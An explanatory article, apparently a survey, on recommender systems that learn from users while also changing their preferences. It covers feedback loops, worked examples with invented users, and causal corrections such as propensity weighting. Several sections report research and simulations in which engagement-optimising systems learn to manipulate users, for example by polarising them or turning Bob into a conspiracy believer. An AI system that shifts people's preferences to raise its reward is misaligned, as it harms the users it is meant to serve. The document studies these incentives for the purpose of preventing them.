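# What it means for a recommender system to serve its users' preferences when it also changes them

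## How a recommender learns from people it also influences

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as films, songs, news articles, products or other people's posts, to show each user from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Early systems in the 1990s helped people cope with the articles, songs and videos they received through email lists, according to *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024). Platforms such as YouTube, Netflix and TikTok now run recommenders for very large audiences. In a May 2019 forum post, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon put the time people spent on Facebook at about a billion hours a day in 2017, and on YouTube at more than a billion in 2019, though recommenders do not determine how all of that time is spent.

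Few people tell a recommender what they want, so it has to infer this from what they do. But what they do depends on what it has shown them, and its recommendations may also change what they want. "Serving users' preferences" can therefore mean serving the wants that show in today's clicks, a steadier taste behind those clicks, the wants people would have had without the recommender's influence, or the wants they approve of when they stop to think.

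### Showing, logging, retraining

Recommenders usually rely on predictions of behaviour. In an interview on the Sentinel blog, Vendrov described a typical model as one that predicts how likely you are to click on a video if the system shows it to you, and how long you would watch. Clicks, watch time, likes and return visits are collectively called engagement.

*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) describes the process step by step. At the start, the system has no data and recommends items at random. It records the ratings in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, entering a zero wherever the user did not consume the item. It then fits a model to the table. In matrix factorisation, a common choice, the model gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, and predicts a rating by multiplying the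 two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The system uses the fitted numbers to compute the probability of showing each item to each user next. The platform decides what this step favours, such as high predicted ratings, more consumption, or as much variety as possible without reducing users' utility by more than a tenth. After new ratings come in, the system refits the model to all the data collected so far and repeats the cycle.

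A recommender's policy is its rule for choosing the next items to show a user, based on that user's history. The interaction log records what the system showed each user and what the user did. After the first round, the log holds responses only to items that an earlier version of the model picked.

### Two feedback loops

Krauth and colleagues give a small example of how a recommender can miss differences between users. One viewer likes drama and horror films, and another likes drama and science fiction. By chance, the system shows both a drama first, and both rate it highly. The system predicts that they will like other dramas, shows them more, gets more high ratings, and ends up treating the two viewers as if they had the same taste. If it had shown them a science fiction film in the second round, only one might have liked it, and their ratings would have shown the difference.

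This is the data feedback loop, in which past recommendations determine which data the system learns from. In Krauth and colleagues' causal diagram, users' true preferences affect every rating, but recommendations don't affect those preferences. The two viewers still want the same films they wanted at the beginning, and the system has failed to identify those films.

In the influence feedback loop, recommendations change the preferences themselves. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish five loops by which part of the pipeline a decision acts on. Their individual feedback loop is the influence loop, and their example is a reader whose political opinions shift with the news articles a recommender selects. Three of the others fall under the data loop as defined here. Decisions can determine which examples enter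 the training set. They can alter the measured record of a person, since viewing time depends on what the system suggested, whether or not the person's interests have changed. They can also drive some people off the platform, so the system stops collecting data from them.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated these loops with 1,000 users and a single item. Each user has an interest in the item between 0 and 1, the model predicts clicks from the user's past clicks, and the system shows the item whenever the prediction exceeds 0.5. In one run, showing the item raised a user's interest and not showing it lowered it. Interest rose among users who began above 0.5 and fell among those who began below it, which split the population in two. In another run, interests stayed fixed, but the system started with a record that understated one group's interest by 0.2. Here the loop helped, because new responses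 corrected the record, and after 50,000 steps the understatement had almost disappeared.

The pull in the first run is an assumption of the simulation, so the result isn't evidence of how strongly a real news feed influences people. Better measurement fixed the second problem but could not have fixed the first, because the system was already measuring the polarised population's interests correctly after those interests had changed.

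Standard recommenders don't account for their own influence on users. As Dean and colleagues point out, models that assign each viewer a list of numbers treat those numbers as fixed. They propose instead to model the recommender and the user as two coupled systems, each with an internal state that the other's output updates. In their toy example of boredom, a user's watch time is the quality of the video multiplied by her attention span, and her next attention span is half the present one plus the quality of the video. If quality stays at 1, attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the platform then halves the quality, a model that treats attention as fixed predicts a watch time of 1, which is correct for the first session. But attention then falls to 1.5, then to 1.25, and gradually approaches 1, so watch time ends up near 0.5, half of what the model predicted. The same error occurs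 when a model treats preferences as fixed but recommendations change them.

Both loops can run at once, and they can look alike in a log. Someone who clicks on more and more drama may have come to like it more, or the system may have stopped offering anything else. Defining users' interests as a stable taste behind distorted data covers only the second case. Krauth and colleagues sketch an extension to preferences that vary over time, but those preferences change with the date, regardless of what is recommended. How often recommenders change preferences in practice is disputed.

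### Notation

The symbols mostly follow *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022). At time t the recommender shows a slate sₜ, a list of items, and the user chooses an item xₜ from it. The policy π takes all the slates and choices up to time t and produces the next slate, sₜ₊₁. The user's preferences at time t are a function uₜ that gives every item a number. The reward r(x, u) is the value of item x under preferences u. Carroll and colleagues represent both items and preferences as lists of numbers, and compute the reward with the same multiply-and-add rule as in matrix factorisation.

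No one observes uₜ, so it must be inferred from choices. This requires a choice model, a rule for how people with given preferences pick from a slate. If the model is wrong, the inferred preferences will be wrong too. In their experiments, Carroll and colleagues use a standard model from economics, in which the chance of picking an item is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by the exponential of β·r(x, uₜ). The higher β is, the more consistently people choose what they value most. If two items have equal shares of the slate and are worth 3 and 2 to a person, that person picks the better one about 73 percent of the time when β = 1 and about 98 percent when β = 4.

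Preferences are part of a user's wider internal state zₜ, which changes according to P(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, sₜ), so the next state depends on both the current state and the slate sₜ. The dependence on sₜ creates the influence feedback loop. Without it, people might still change, but not because of the recommender.

The reward scores a person's choice by a set of preferences, which need not be the ones she has when she meets the item. One can score today's choice by today's preferences, by last year's, or by preferences she never had. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user called Bob. An AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. By his original preferences, each exposure is worth −100, and he would want none even if he were to become a believer. By the believer's preferences,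 each is worth 100. The definitions in the literature differ mostly in which preferences they use to score the choice.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

A log records what happened when the recommender made its usual choices, but people often want to know what would happen if someone else chose. In an invented example, 20 of every 100 users love history films and finish 80 percent of those they see, while the other 80 finish only 10 percent. If the recommender has identified the 20 and shows history films only to them, the completion rate in the log is 80 percent. If someone overrode the system and showed a history film to all 100 users, about 24 would finish it.

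The do-operator, from causal inference, distinguishes the responses a recommender has logged from those an intervention would produce. P(response | show item) describes the logged responses, where the system selected the item for the user. P(response | do(show item)), the interventional distribution, describes the responses if an outside decision put the item in front of people. Setting a variable with "do" cuts its link to whatever normally determines it, which in a recommender is the user's past behaviour. Krauth and colleagues base their correction for the data loop on this distinction.

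An intervention can change a whole recommendation policy as well as a single slate. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* describes a model built to estimate how engagement would change if Netflix replaced its recommender with a random selection or a list of its most popular titles.

Counterfactual questions are harder because they concern how a particular person would have turned out under a different history. An example is what a woman who watched outrage clips for a month would want now if she had not watched them. An experiment does not settle this. Suppose a platform shows such clips to a randomly chosen half of its users, and at the end of the month 50 percent of each half want to see more of them. The platform has learned that the clips did not change the overall share. They may have changed nobody, or they may have won over everyone who would otherwise have stayed away and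 put off everyone who would otherwise have been keen. Both explanations fit the data equally well, but they imply opposite answers to the counterfactual question for every user. Choosing between them requires assumptions about how the same person's preferences would have developed with a different viewing history.

Some definitions still depend on what would have happened without the recommender. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 paper, for example, evaluates a change in preferences against the change that would have occurred anyway. Pagan and colleagues give a reason not to ignore such alternatives. If a system is built on the assumption that people would have turned out the same whatever it decided, it can leave someone worse off because of one unlucky past event, even when it measures that person's present attributes perfectly.

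### Why "aligned with users" needs a definition

Vendrov and Nixon used "aligning" a recommender to mean bringing it closer to users' values. Their leading example was a system that serves what people would want with more information and more time to deliberate, rather than what they want in the moment. In a comment on the post, TedSanders, who then worked on Netflix's recommender, objected to the question of why recommenders are not already aligned, writing, "I genuinely don't know what this means." He asked how one would measure alignment, since without a measure he could not tell whether anyone was making progress. He was certain that people would prefer Netflix's or YouTube's recommendations to a uniformly random selection, so he considered the systems already aligned in that basic sense.

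The objection is a good one, and it applies to Vendrov and Nixon's own example, which has a target but no way to compute it. The obvious substitutes also have problems. TedSanders wrote that only a small fraction of Netflix users rate anything, and that people say they prefer uplifting documentaries but watch crime shows. He did not know how to interpret it if recommendations based on stated preferences led more people to cancel. He thought subscriptions might serve as a test, since Netflix earns its money from them and not from viewing hours. Another reader, who had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time, doubted even the comparison with random selection.

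The influence loop makes the comparison with random selection even less reliable. A long-standing user who is asked whether she prefers the recommendations to a random list will judge by her current preferences. If the recommendations helped form those preferences, they also helped produce her yes. Her yes may still be a good one, since people often acquire tastes they are glad to have. But the test uses uₜ in the second slot of the reward without justification, and a recommender that had deliberately changed Bob's preferences would pass it.

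### Ana's three sessions

An invented user, Ana, lets us compare the definitions on the same facts. She has three sessions and sees one kind of item in each: history films (A), outrage clips (B) or language lessons (C). At any time she has one of three tastes, and she values the items differently under each.

| Ana's taste | History films (A) | Outrage clips (B) | Language lessons (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
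| Starting taste | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Shifted taste | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Grown taste | 5 | 3 | 7 |

What she has seen so far determines which taste she brings to the next session.

| What Ana has seen | Her taste in the next session |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Starting |
| B in the latest session | Shifted |
| A or C in the latest session only | Starting |
| A or C in each of the latest two sessions | Grown |

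Counterfactual questions about Ana have definite answers because, unlike a real user, she is defined by a complete set of rules. B clips in the second session are worth 8 to her if she saw B in the first session, but 3 if she saw A. Without a recommender, she watches history films (A) in all three sessions.

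## Serving the preferences that behaviour shows

The simplest definition of what users want is whatever they choose. Economists call this idea revealed preference. A person who picks one option over another reveals that she prefers it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, describe personalised recommenders as an application of this idea, because these systems model a user's tastes from her past behaviour.

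### The case for trusting choices

Users give something up when they make a choice. If Ana spends an hour on outrage clips, she can't spend it on anything else. She gives up almost nothing to answer a survey, and Franklin and colleagues point out that people may answer dishonestly, or differently when the wording changes. Every session also produces more choices without anyone filling in a form, and these choices predict later ones well. According to Franklin and colleagues, platforms have largely abandoned systems that included users' ratings because those systems were worse at predicting behaviour. A platform that follows choices also doesn't have to judge what is good for people, such as whether language lessons are a better use of Ana's evening than outrage clips.

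Retention, meaning whether people keep coming back or keep paying, applies the same idea over a longer period. It can be better evidence of what people want than a click, because a viewer may regret a click within seconds, while a subscriber who has renewed every month for three years has had many chances to leave.

The evidence about prediction is weaker than it looks, because if we compare ratings with clicks by how well each predicts clicks, we assume that clicks are what matters. A rating could be a poor guide to what Ana watches next but still help us learn what she was glad to have watched.

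The platform also has to make some judgements. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observed behaviour can't reveal both a person's preferences and how rational she is without normative assumptions. If Ana keeps choosing outrage clips, she may like them, or she may dislike them and be choosing badly. In the choice model introduced earlier, the choice between these explanations depends on β, and whoever sets β high assumes that people rarely choose against their own preferences. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that behavioural data are skewed towards fast, emotional reactions, which are easier to predict than considered judgements.

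### The real-time objective

Suppose that behaviour did show preferences perfectly. Since preferences change, the platform would still have to decide which ones count. The natural reading of revealed preference is that each choice counts at the value it has for the person at the moment she makes it. The best policy π is then the one that maximises

E_π[ Σₜ r(xₜ, uₜ) ], with t running from 1 to H.

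Here E_π is the average over everything that could happen under policy π, and H is the optimisation horizon, the number of steps whose rewards the system takes into account. Carroll and colleagues (2024) call this objective real-time reward. It is appealing because the person living through each moment is the one who judges it.

A platform can end up with this objective without writing it down. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a series of steps. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes how designers usually apply it to recommendation. The system works from a summary of recent engagement, such as a user's clicks in each category over the last hour, six hours and day. It recommends an item or a bundle of items, and its reward comes from clicks, likes or similar signals. A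 discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. A reward k steps away has γᵏ times the weight of an immediate one, so when γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts. According to Kasirzadeh and Evans, Facebook was among the large platforms that had begun to use such systems.

Carroll and colleagues show why this amounts to real-time reward. The reward at step t is the user's engagement at that step. This engagement reflects uₜ because it comes from the user as she is then, so adding up the rewards gives the sum above. Using engagement data therefore means judging each step by current preferences, even though the designer never chose to do so. The match is only approximate because it treats engagement as value.

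For Ana, the objective gives these scores:

| Items shown | Tastes she brings to the sessions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| B, B, B | Starting, Shifted, Shifted | 3 + 8 + 8 = 19 |
| A, A, C | Starting, Starting, Grown | 5 + 5 + 7 = 17 |
| A, A, A (no recommender) | Starting, Starting, Grown | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 |

The sequence B, B, B has the highest score. The system shows Ana outrage clips in the first session, even though they are worth 3 to her and history films would have been worth 5, because the clips give her a taste that makes the next two sessions worth 8 each.

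The objective does not inherently favour outrage. If language lessons were worth 10 instead of 7 once Ana's taste had grown, A, A, C would score 20 and win. The system is rewarded for producing whichever taste yields the most reward over the horizon, after subtracting any reward lost while developing it.

### The influence incentive

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a baseline policy π₀ that takes no action. Under π₀, the course of a person's preferences over time has the probability distribution P(u₁, …, u_H | π₀). A policy π influences her if P(u₁, …, u_H | π) differs from this. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences her. The definition requires this of every optimal policy because, if even one did not influence her, the platform could use that one without doing worse on the objective.

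Without a recommender, Ana's tastes would be Starting, Starting, Grown. The sequence A, A, C leaves this progression unchanged and still improves on history films alone. B, B, B changes it and is the only optimal sequence, so the real-time objective creates an influence incentive in her case.

Under this definition, an objective can create an influence incentive even when changing people's preferences does not help the system raise its score. Carroll and colleagues give the example of an objective that rewards a policy only for being random, which would create an influence incentive if random recommendations happened to change people's preferences. Earlier definitions, based on causal diagrams, counted only influence that helps the system raise its score. The broader definition suits a user who cares about what happens to her and not about why, but it also means that an influence incentive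 does not prove anything like manipulation.

The case of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows that a policy can increase total reward despite a large initial loss. The second exposure cancels the loss from the first, and the third produces a net gain. For any horizon longer than two steps, the optimal policy under real-time reward is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases. A person has initial preferences u and could acquire new ones, u′. Only one particular action, taken in one particular situation that the system can reach, brings about the change, and nothing reverses it. There are finitely many situations, and no chance is involved. Let v′ be the average reward per step that some policy achieves in the long run after the change, judged by u′. Let v be the highest long-run average that any policy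 achieves without ever making the change, judged by u. If

v′ − v > ε for some ε > 0,

then for every sufficiently long horizon, real-time reward creates an influence incentive.

The proof constructs a policy that outperforms every policy that leaves the person alone. It takes the shortest route to the situation where the change is possible, makes the change, and from then on does whatever earns v′. It may lose a great deal of reward on the way, but that loss is fixed, while its later advantage grows by more than ε per step. After h steps its lead is roughly (v′ − v)h minus the initial loss, which eventually becomes positive and stays positive. Because the setting is finite, there is a single horizon beyond which the policy is ahead of all the alternatives.

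If some reachable preferences are easier to satisfy than the present ones, a system that plans far enough ahead will produce them. The strength of the person's initial objection affects only how far ahead the system has to plan. The theorem as stated doesn't cover Bob and Ana, because both can revert when the system stops showing them the clips, but the same arithmetic determines the outcome in their cases. The theorem doesn't show how often a recommender could give real people such preferences, or whether a system in training would learn to do so.

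### Comparing one self with another

A defender of real-time reward can accept all this and still argue that the change is an improvement. If the numbers are right, Bob the believer gains more than the original Bob loses, and our discomfort comes from siding with the original Bob. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument depends on two contested assumptions: that a life's value is the sum of the values of its moments, and that the numbers a person gives under different preferences can be compared. They accept the first for the sake of their analysis and take no position on the second.

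A second example shows a problem with comparing values across different sets of preferences. A person has two possible sets. Under the first, being left alone is worth 5 and being influenced is worth 0. Under the second, being left alone is worth 25 and being influenced is worth 20. Influencing her produces the second set, and leaving her alone restores the first. Under both sets, being left alone is better by 5. Starting from the first set, leaving her alone for three steps earns 15, while influencing her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. A system that maximises the total will therefore influence her, against both sets of preferences, because the second set assigns higher values to both options.

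Showing that she really is better off at 20 than at 5 would require a method of measuring preferences that gets their absolute levels right as well as their order. Watch time is not guaranteed to do this, because a person who watches twice as much after her tastes change may not value her viewing twice as highly.

Letting Bob object more strongly doesn't help either. If the original Bob made his objection stronger in proportion to the horizon, the system would no longer gain by influencing him. But the believer could raise his own numbers in reply, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this contest has no end. Whether satisfying a changed preference benefits a person at all is a further question about welfare.

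### Optimising only the next step

The gains from influence come later, so one proposed fix is to make the system myopic. A myopic system has a horizon of one, so at each step it maximises E[r(xₜ, uₜ)] and ignores the slate's effect on uₜ₊₁. For Ana, it chooses history films in the first two sessions, because they are worth 5 and the other options are worth 3 and 1. By the third session she has her grown taste, and the system chooses language lessons, worth 7. The resulting sequence, A, A, C, leaves the course of her tastes unchanged and scores only two points less than B, B, B.

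But the outcome depends on her starting values. Suppose outrage clips were worth 6 to her starting taste instead of 3. The myopic system would show them first because 6 is more than 5. Her taste would then shift, making them worth 8, so the system would show them again in both remaining sessions. It would have produced B, B, B without considering future sessions. A system that ignores the future won't give up immediate value to change a user's taste, but it will still change her taste when the content with the highest immediate value has that effect.

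Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show that myopia can make things worse. A user who trusts a news service gets more immediate reward from a clickbait headline than from proper news, but reading the clickbait leaves her disillusioned, and she values later recommendations less. A myopic system shows her clickbait because it ignores that later loss. A system that looks at least one step further ahead, and replans at each step, shows her news. A system that plans for a fixed number of steps and then stops shows her news until the last step, then clickbait, because there are no later recommendations for her to value less. According to a 2019 talk that Carroll and colleagues cite, YouTube had this problem in mind when it explored longer horizons.

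This example explains why researchers have given opposite advice about horizons. Carroll and colleagues identify three effects of lengthening one:

- **More kinds of influence become possible.** If changing someone's mind takes twenty steps, a system trained over ten can't carry it out during training.
- **Slow influence becomes worthwhile.** The system has more time to recover what it gave up at the start, as with Bob.
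- **Delayed costs start to count.** If influence eventually lowers engagement, as clickbait does, a longer horizon gives the system a reason to avoid it.

All three can apply to the same influence. In one of their worked examples, leaving a user alone earns 1 at every step. Influencing her earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. At a horizon of one step, influence can't yet change her preferences. From two to five steps it can, but it earns less than leaving her alone. At five steps, the totals are 4 for influence and 5 for leaving her alone. Influence is optimal from six steps, where the totals are 10 and 6, to fifteen steps, where they are 19 and 15. At sixteen steps the totals are 15 and 16, and influence is not optimal at that or any longer horizon. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and for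 no even one.

No single horizon prevents every kind of harmful influence. A platform that lengthens its horizon to discourage clickbait may reward the system for building user habits that take weeks to form. Choosing a horizon requires knowing how quickly each kind of influence works and whether its harm ever shows up in engagement. If a person comes to like something she would once have hated, and goes on liking it, the harm may never show up there.

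### When a myopic system plans ahead anyway

A system's horizon can also be hard to identify. In 2016, YouTube recommended videos according to their predicted watch time over a whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that regular retraining can make a system like this behave as if it planned ahead, even though it looks myopic because it picks one video at a time without explicit planning.

A model predicts how much a user will watch over the rest of the session if shown each candidate video. The system shows the video with the highest prediction, retrains the model on data about what follows, and repeats the process. Each prediction includes the effects of whatever the system will show later, because later videos contribute to the session's watch time. Choosing the highest prediction improves the system's policy for selecting videos, and retraining updates the predictions to reflect the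 improved policy, so the next round of choices can improve it further. Standard reinforcement learning methods use the same cycle, and with sufficiently accurate predictions this process reaches the same optimum.

If Ana's platform predicted her total across three sessions and always chose the item with the highest prediction, repeated retraining could lead it to choose B in all three sessions. The system's effective horizon is the period covered by the longest-term measure it predicts.

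This matters most for retention, which appeals to designers because it measures more than momentary clicks. A system that chooses each item by its predicted effect on whether someone is still subscribed next year in effect has a one-year horizon, which gives it an incentive to avoid clickbait. It also has a year to make up for any early losses from changing what the subscriber wants, and her renewal will reflect whatever preferences she has by then. Carroll and colleagues add that real systems may fall well short of the optimum, because predicting that far ahead is difficult, users and catalogues keep changing, and platforms often filter and reorder the results to add variety.

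### Early simulations

An objective can reward a system for influencing its users even if the system never learns to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive present if some behaviour would raise the system's score, and hidden if the system wouldn't learn that behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training. They worry that an ordinary change in training might expose a hidden incentive.

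They tested this first on very simple problems. In one, a program predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is 0. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other stop varying from the next step on, which reduces later errors but makes the current guess worse. In another, a program repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more immediately, but cooperating raises the next step's reward by a full point. A program set to maximise only its immediate reward should defect.

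Learners with ordinary training almost always behaved as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up present reward for later reward, although each was still trained only on the present step. Learners that happened to do this had higher scores when the replacements were made, so they were copied more often.

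Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without this kind of selection. They ran Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much each action earns, with γ set to 0 and no population. In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected after defecting, which earns −½. It therefore estimated cooperation to be about as good as defection, even though defecting always earns more at the present step. So a program can give up present reward for future reward even when its designer sets γ to 0.

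Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender. At each step, a user of one type arrives, and a small neural network trained to predict clicks chooses which kind of article to put at the top. The user clicks according to her interests. Her interest in the top article's topic then rises, and users of her type become more or less likely to return depending on how much the article interested her. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved the accuracy of the predictions but also made users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of user. Among systems of equal accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 percent, and caused less change below that.

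The drift in interests was built into the simulation, so the result is not evidence that news feeds change people. It does show that the training method can affect how much a system exploits such drift, even when the system is scored only on the accuracy of its predictions. A platform applies a similar kind of selection when it tests several versions of its recommender and keeps the one with the best numbers.

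Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from any investment it makes. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in the simple problems to nearly the level seen in ordinary training, except in some runs with small populations. The remedy did not work well in the news recommender.

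Kasirzadeh and Evans examined the reinforcement learning systems that researchers were then proposing for news and social media. They define "user tampering" as a system changing users' opinions through its recommendations as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. They begin with two students who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the photos. The system's records of the two are identical, yet the first student is more likely to click on an article about national politics. An accurate causal diagram therefore needs a variable for users' opinions, which the system doesn't observe. Recommendations can change those opinions, the opinions affect later clicks, and the clicks determine the reward. A system can therefore increase its reward by changing opinions it has no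 record of, because it only has to learn that some sequences of articles lead to more clicks.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that existing remedies for related problems, where a system interferes with its own reward signal, don't block this path. They also simulated a recommender of political content. A Q-learning system consistently learned to polarise its simulated users with early recommendations, which made later recommendations that matched their new opinions more likely to succeed. The simulation was far smaller than any real platform, and its users were designed to be susceptible, although it was modelled on a known cause of opinion change among social media users. It shows that a standard algorithm can find this strategy when the opportunity exists. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues still considered it an open question whether deployed recommenders find such strategies.

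## Serving a fixed preference recovered by correcting for what was shown

On another view, a person has a stable preference and the feedback loop distorts only the system's estimate of it. In the notation above, uₜ is the same function u at every step, and the platform should serve u. To estimate u, the platform needs the interventional distribution, P(response | do(show item)), rather than the distribution of logged responses.

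How much of a video people watch can depend heavily on whether a recommender chose it or it was shown at random. *When Category Means Move* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases in KuaiRand, a public log of short-video viewing in which the platform sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583. For the same 12,472 users and the same 5,486 videos, people watched on average about 34 percent of a video when the recommender had chosen it and about 13 percent when it was chosen at random. The log doesn't record where in the list each video appeared, so position may account for some of the gap. The ranking of the 38 content categories changed much less than the average share watched. Seven of the top ten categories under random selection were also in the top ten in the ordinary log.

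### Why pooled ratings mislead

In Krauth and colleagues' causal graph, recommendations affect ratings, recommendations and ratings together determine the estimate of users' preferences, and that estimate determines the next recommendations. The users' true preferences stay fixed.

Most systems pool the ratings from all rounds and fit a model as if each round's data were independent. That would be correct if the system recommended at random. Otherwise, being shown an item is evidence about a user's taste, because the system chose the item based on her earlier ratings. Her taste affected those ratings and also affects the new one. The people who see an item are therefore not a representative sample of users, and collecting more data in the same way doesn't correct this.

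The intervention do(show item) removes the arrow from the estimate to the recommendation, so seeing an item no longer carries information about taste. Krauth and colleagues show that the interventional distributions of separate rounds can be multiplied together as if the rounds were independent, which is what the pooled model needs. A platform can also compute them without recommending at random. In the graph, earlier ratings reach the next recommendation only through the estimate, so it is enough to compare ratings made under the same estimate and then average over estimates:

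P(rating | do(show item)) = Σ P(rating | show item, estimate) · P(estimate)

In most causal problems, the hard part is finding out what decided who got the treatment. A recommender platform wrote the rule that decided what each user was shown, and it can look up the estimate it used.

### Weighting each rating by its chance of appearing

The usual way to make this correction is inverse propensity weighting, which weights each rating by one divided by its propensity. The propensity is the probability that a given user's rating of a given item ends up in the data.

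Suppose 100 users would rate a film 5 and another 100 would rate it 1. The system shows the film to each user in the first group with probability 0.9 and to each user in the second with probability 0.1, and everyone who sees it rates it. The log then holds about 90 fives and 10 ones, with a mean of 4.6. If we divide each rating by the probability that the user was shown the film, the fives add up to 90 × 5 / 0.9 = 500 and the ones to 10 × 1 / 0.1 = 100. Dividing the total of 600 by the 200 users gives 3.0, the mean the platform would have found by showing the film to everybody.

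No user would rate the film 3, and the platform doesn't base its recommendations on that average. It uses the weights to fit its model of individual tastes. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues did this for matrix factorisation in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016) by dividing each prediction error by its propensity.

They also showed that an unweighted test can favour the worse of two sets of predictions. They filled in a table of film ratings so that every rating was known, then hid about 95 percent of them, low ratings more often than high ones. One set of predictions changed some of the true one-star ratings to fives, and the other changed an equal number of four-star ratings to fives. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026, but the unweighted estimates from the visible ratings were 0.011 and 0.173. The first set looked better because few of the one-star ratings it got wrong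 were visible. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

On real data, they trained on ratings of songs and coats that people had picked for themselves and tested on ratings of randomly chosen ones. Weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.891 to 0.989 for songs and from 1.202 to 1.093 for coats. Because users had chosen which items to rate, they had to estimate the propensities. They used a small sample of ratings of randomly chosen songs for the song data, and a model based on facts such as a shopper's age and a coat's colour for the coat data.

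Weighting gives the right mean on average, but any single estimate can be far off. With ten users in each group instead of 100, about one person from the second group sees the film, and her rating counts ten times. If nine people from the first group see it and nobody from the second does, the weighted mean is 2.5. If nine from the first and two from the second see it, the mean is 3.5.

A related method, off-policy correction, reweights data logged under an old policy to train a new one. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), adding it to a live video recommender nearly tripled how often the system nominated videos from outside the historically top ranks. A further adjustment for showing several items at once raised watch time by 0.85 percent. These figures show that the correction changes what people see, but not whether it brought the system closer to anyone's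 stable taste.

### When users do the choosing

A platform knows the probabilities its own software used, but not why people search for one film and ignore another. If the same hidden cause affects what they watch and how they rate it, the ratings are biased in a way that the platform's own records can't correct. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2018), in *The Deconfounded Recommender*, try to infer such causes from the pattern of who watched what. Their example is a viewer who mostly watches westerns but has also enjoyed two Korean dramas, in a region where foreign films are hard to find. An ordinary model gives the two dramas little weight. Theirs gives them more, because she was unlikely to come across them. The method has four steps:

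1. Ignore the ratings and fit a model of which users watch which films.
2. Use it to compute an expected exposure for every user and film. This number stands in for the hidden causes.
3. Fit the ratings model with the expected exposure as an extra term, whose size can differ from user to user.
4. Predict each user's rating of every film she hasn't seen, as if she had watched it, and rank the films.

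On the song data, the mean squared error for existing users was 1.963 with ordinary matrix factorisation, 1.893 with propensity weighting and 1.768 with this method. The comparison may be unfair to weighting, because Wang and colleagues set the propensities by a fixed formula, whereas Schnabel and colleagues had estimated them from random ratings. For new users in the coat data, though, the deconfounded version had a larger error than ordinary matrix factorisation, 1.540 against 1.490.

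The theory behind the method assumes that no hidden cause affects exposure to just one item, and that the number of items grows without limit. Statisticians have disputed whether these assumptions are enough. *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2019) argues that the general technique can't recover causal effects without further restrictions, which may leave it few uses. *Counterexamples to "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei* (2020) gives two cases in which it fails, though an update accepts that two assumptions Wang and Blei added later would suffice. Wang and Blei (2019), who invented the technique, defend it in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* but do not recommend it when the causes affect one another, as in a time series. For feedback loops, this caveat matters more than the dispute, because today's recommendations depend on yesterday's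 in a system that retrains.

### Items that some users never see

Inverse weighting requires positivity, which means that every recommendation must have some chance of being made, whatever the system currently estimates. If the system in the film example never showed the film to the second group, the weight for that group would be one divided by zero, and the log would contain only fives whether that group hated the film or loved it.

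Recommenders violate positivity all the time. A system that never repeats an item gives it a probability of zero after the first showing, and one that always shows its top-ranked items gives everything else a probability of zero. Krauth and colleagues designed their algorithm, the causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), to work in some of these cases. It runs as follows:

1. Use the latest fitted model to compute the probability p of showing each item to each user, and store these probabilities in the log.
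2. Draw recommendations with those probabilities and collect ratings.
3. Give every rating collected so far a weight based on its p and on the round it came from.
4. Refit the usual model, multiplying each rating's contribution to the loss by its weight.
5. Repeat with the refitted model.

The weights are simplest when the system shows one item to one user per round and never repeats a pair. If there are N possible pairs of users and items, a rating from round k has this weight in round t:

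W = N/(N − k) · [ (t − k) + (N − t)/(N − k + 1) · 1/p ]

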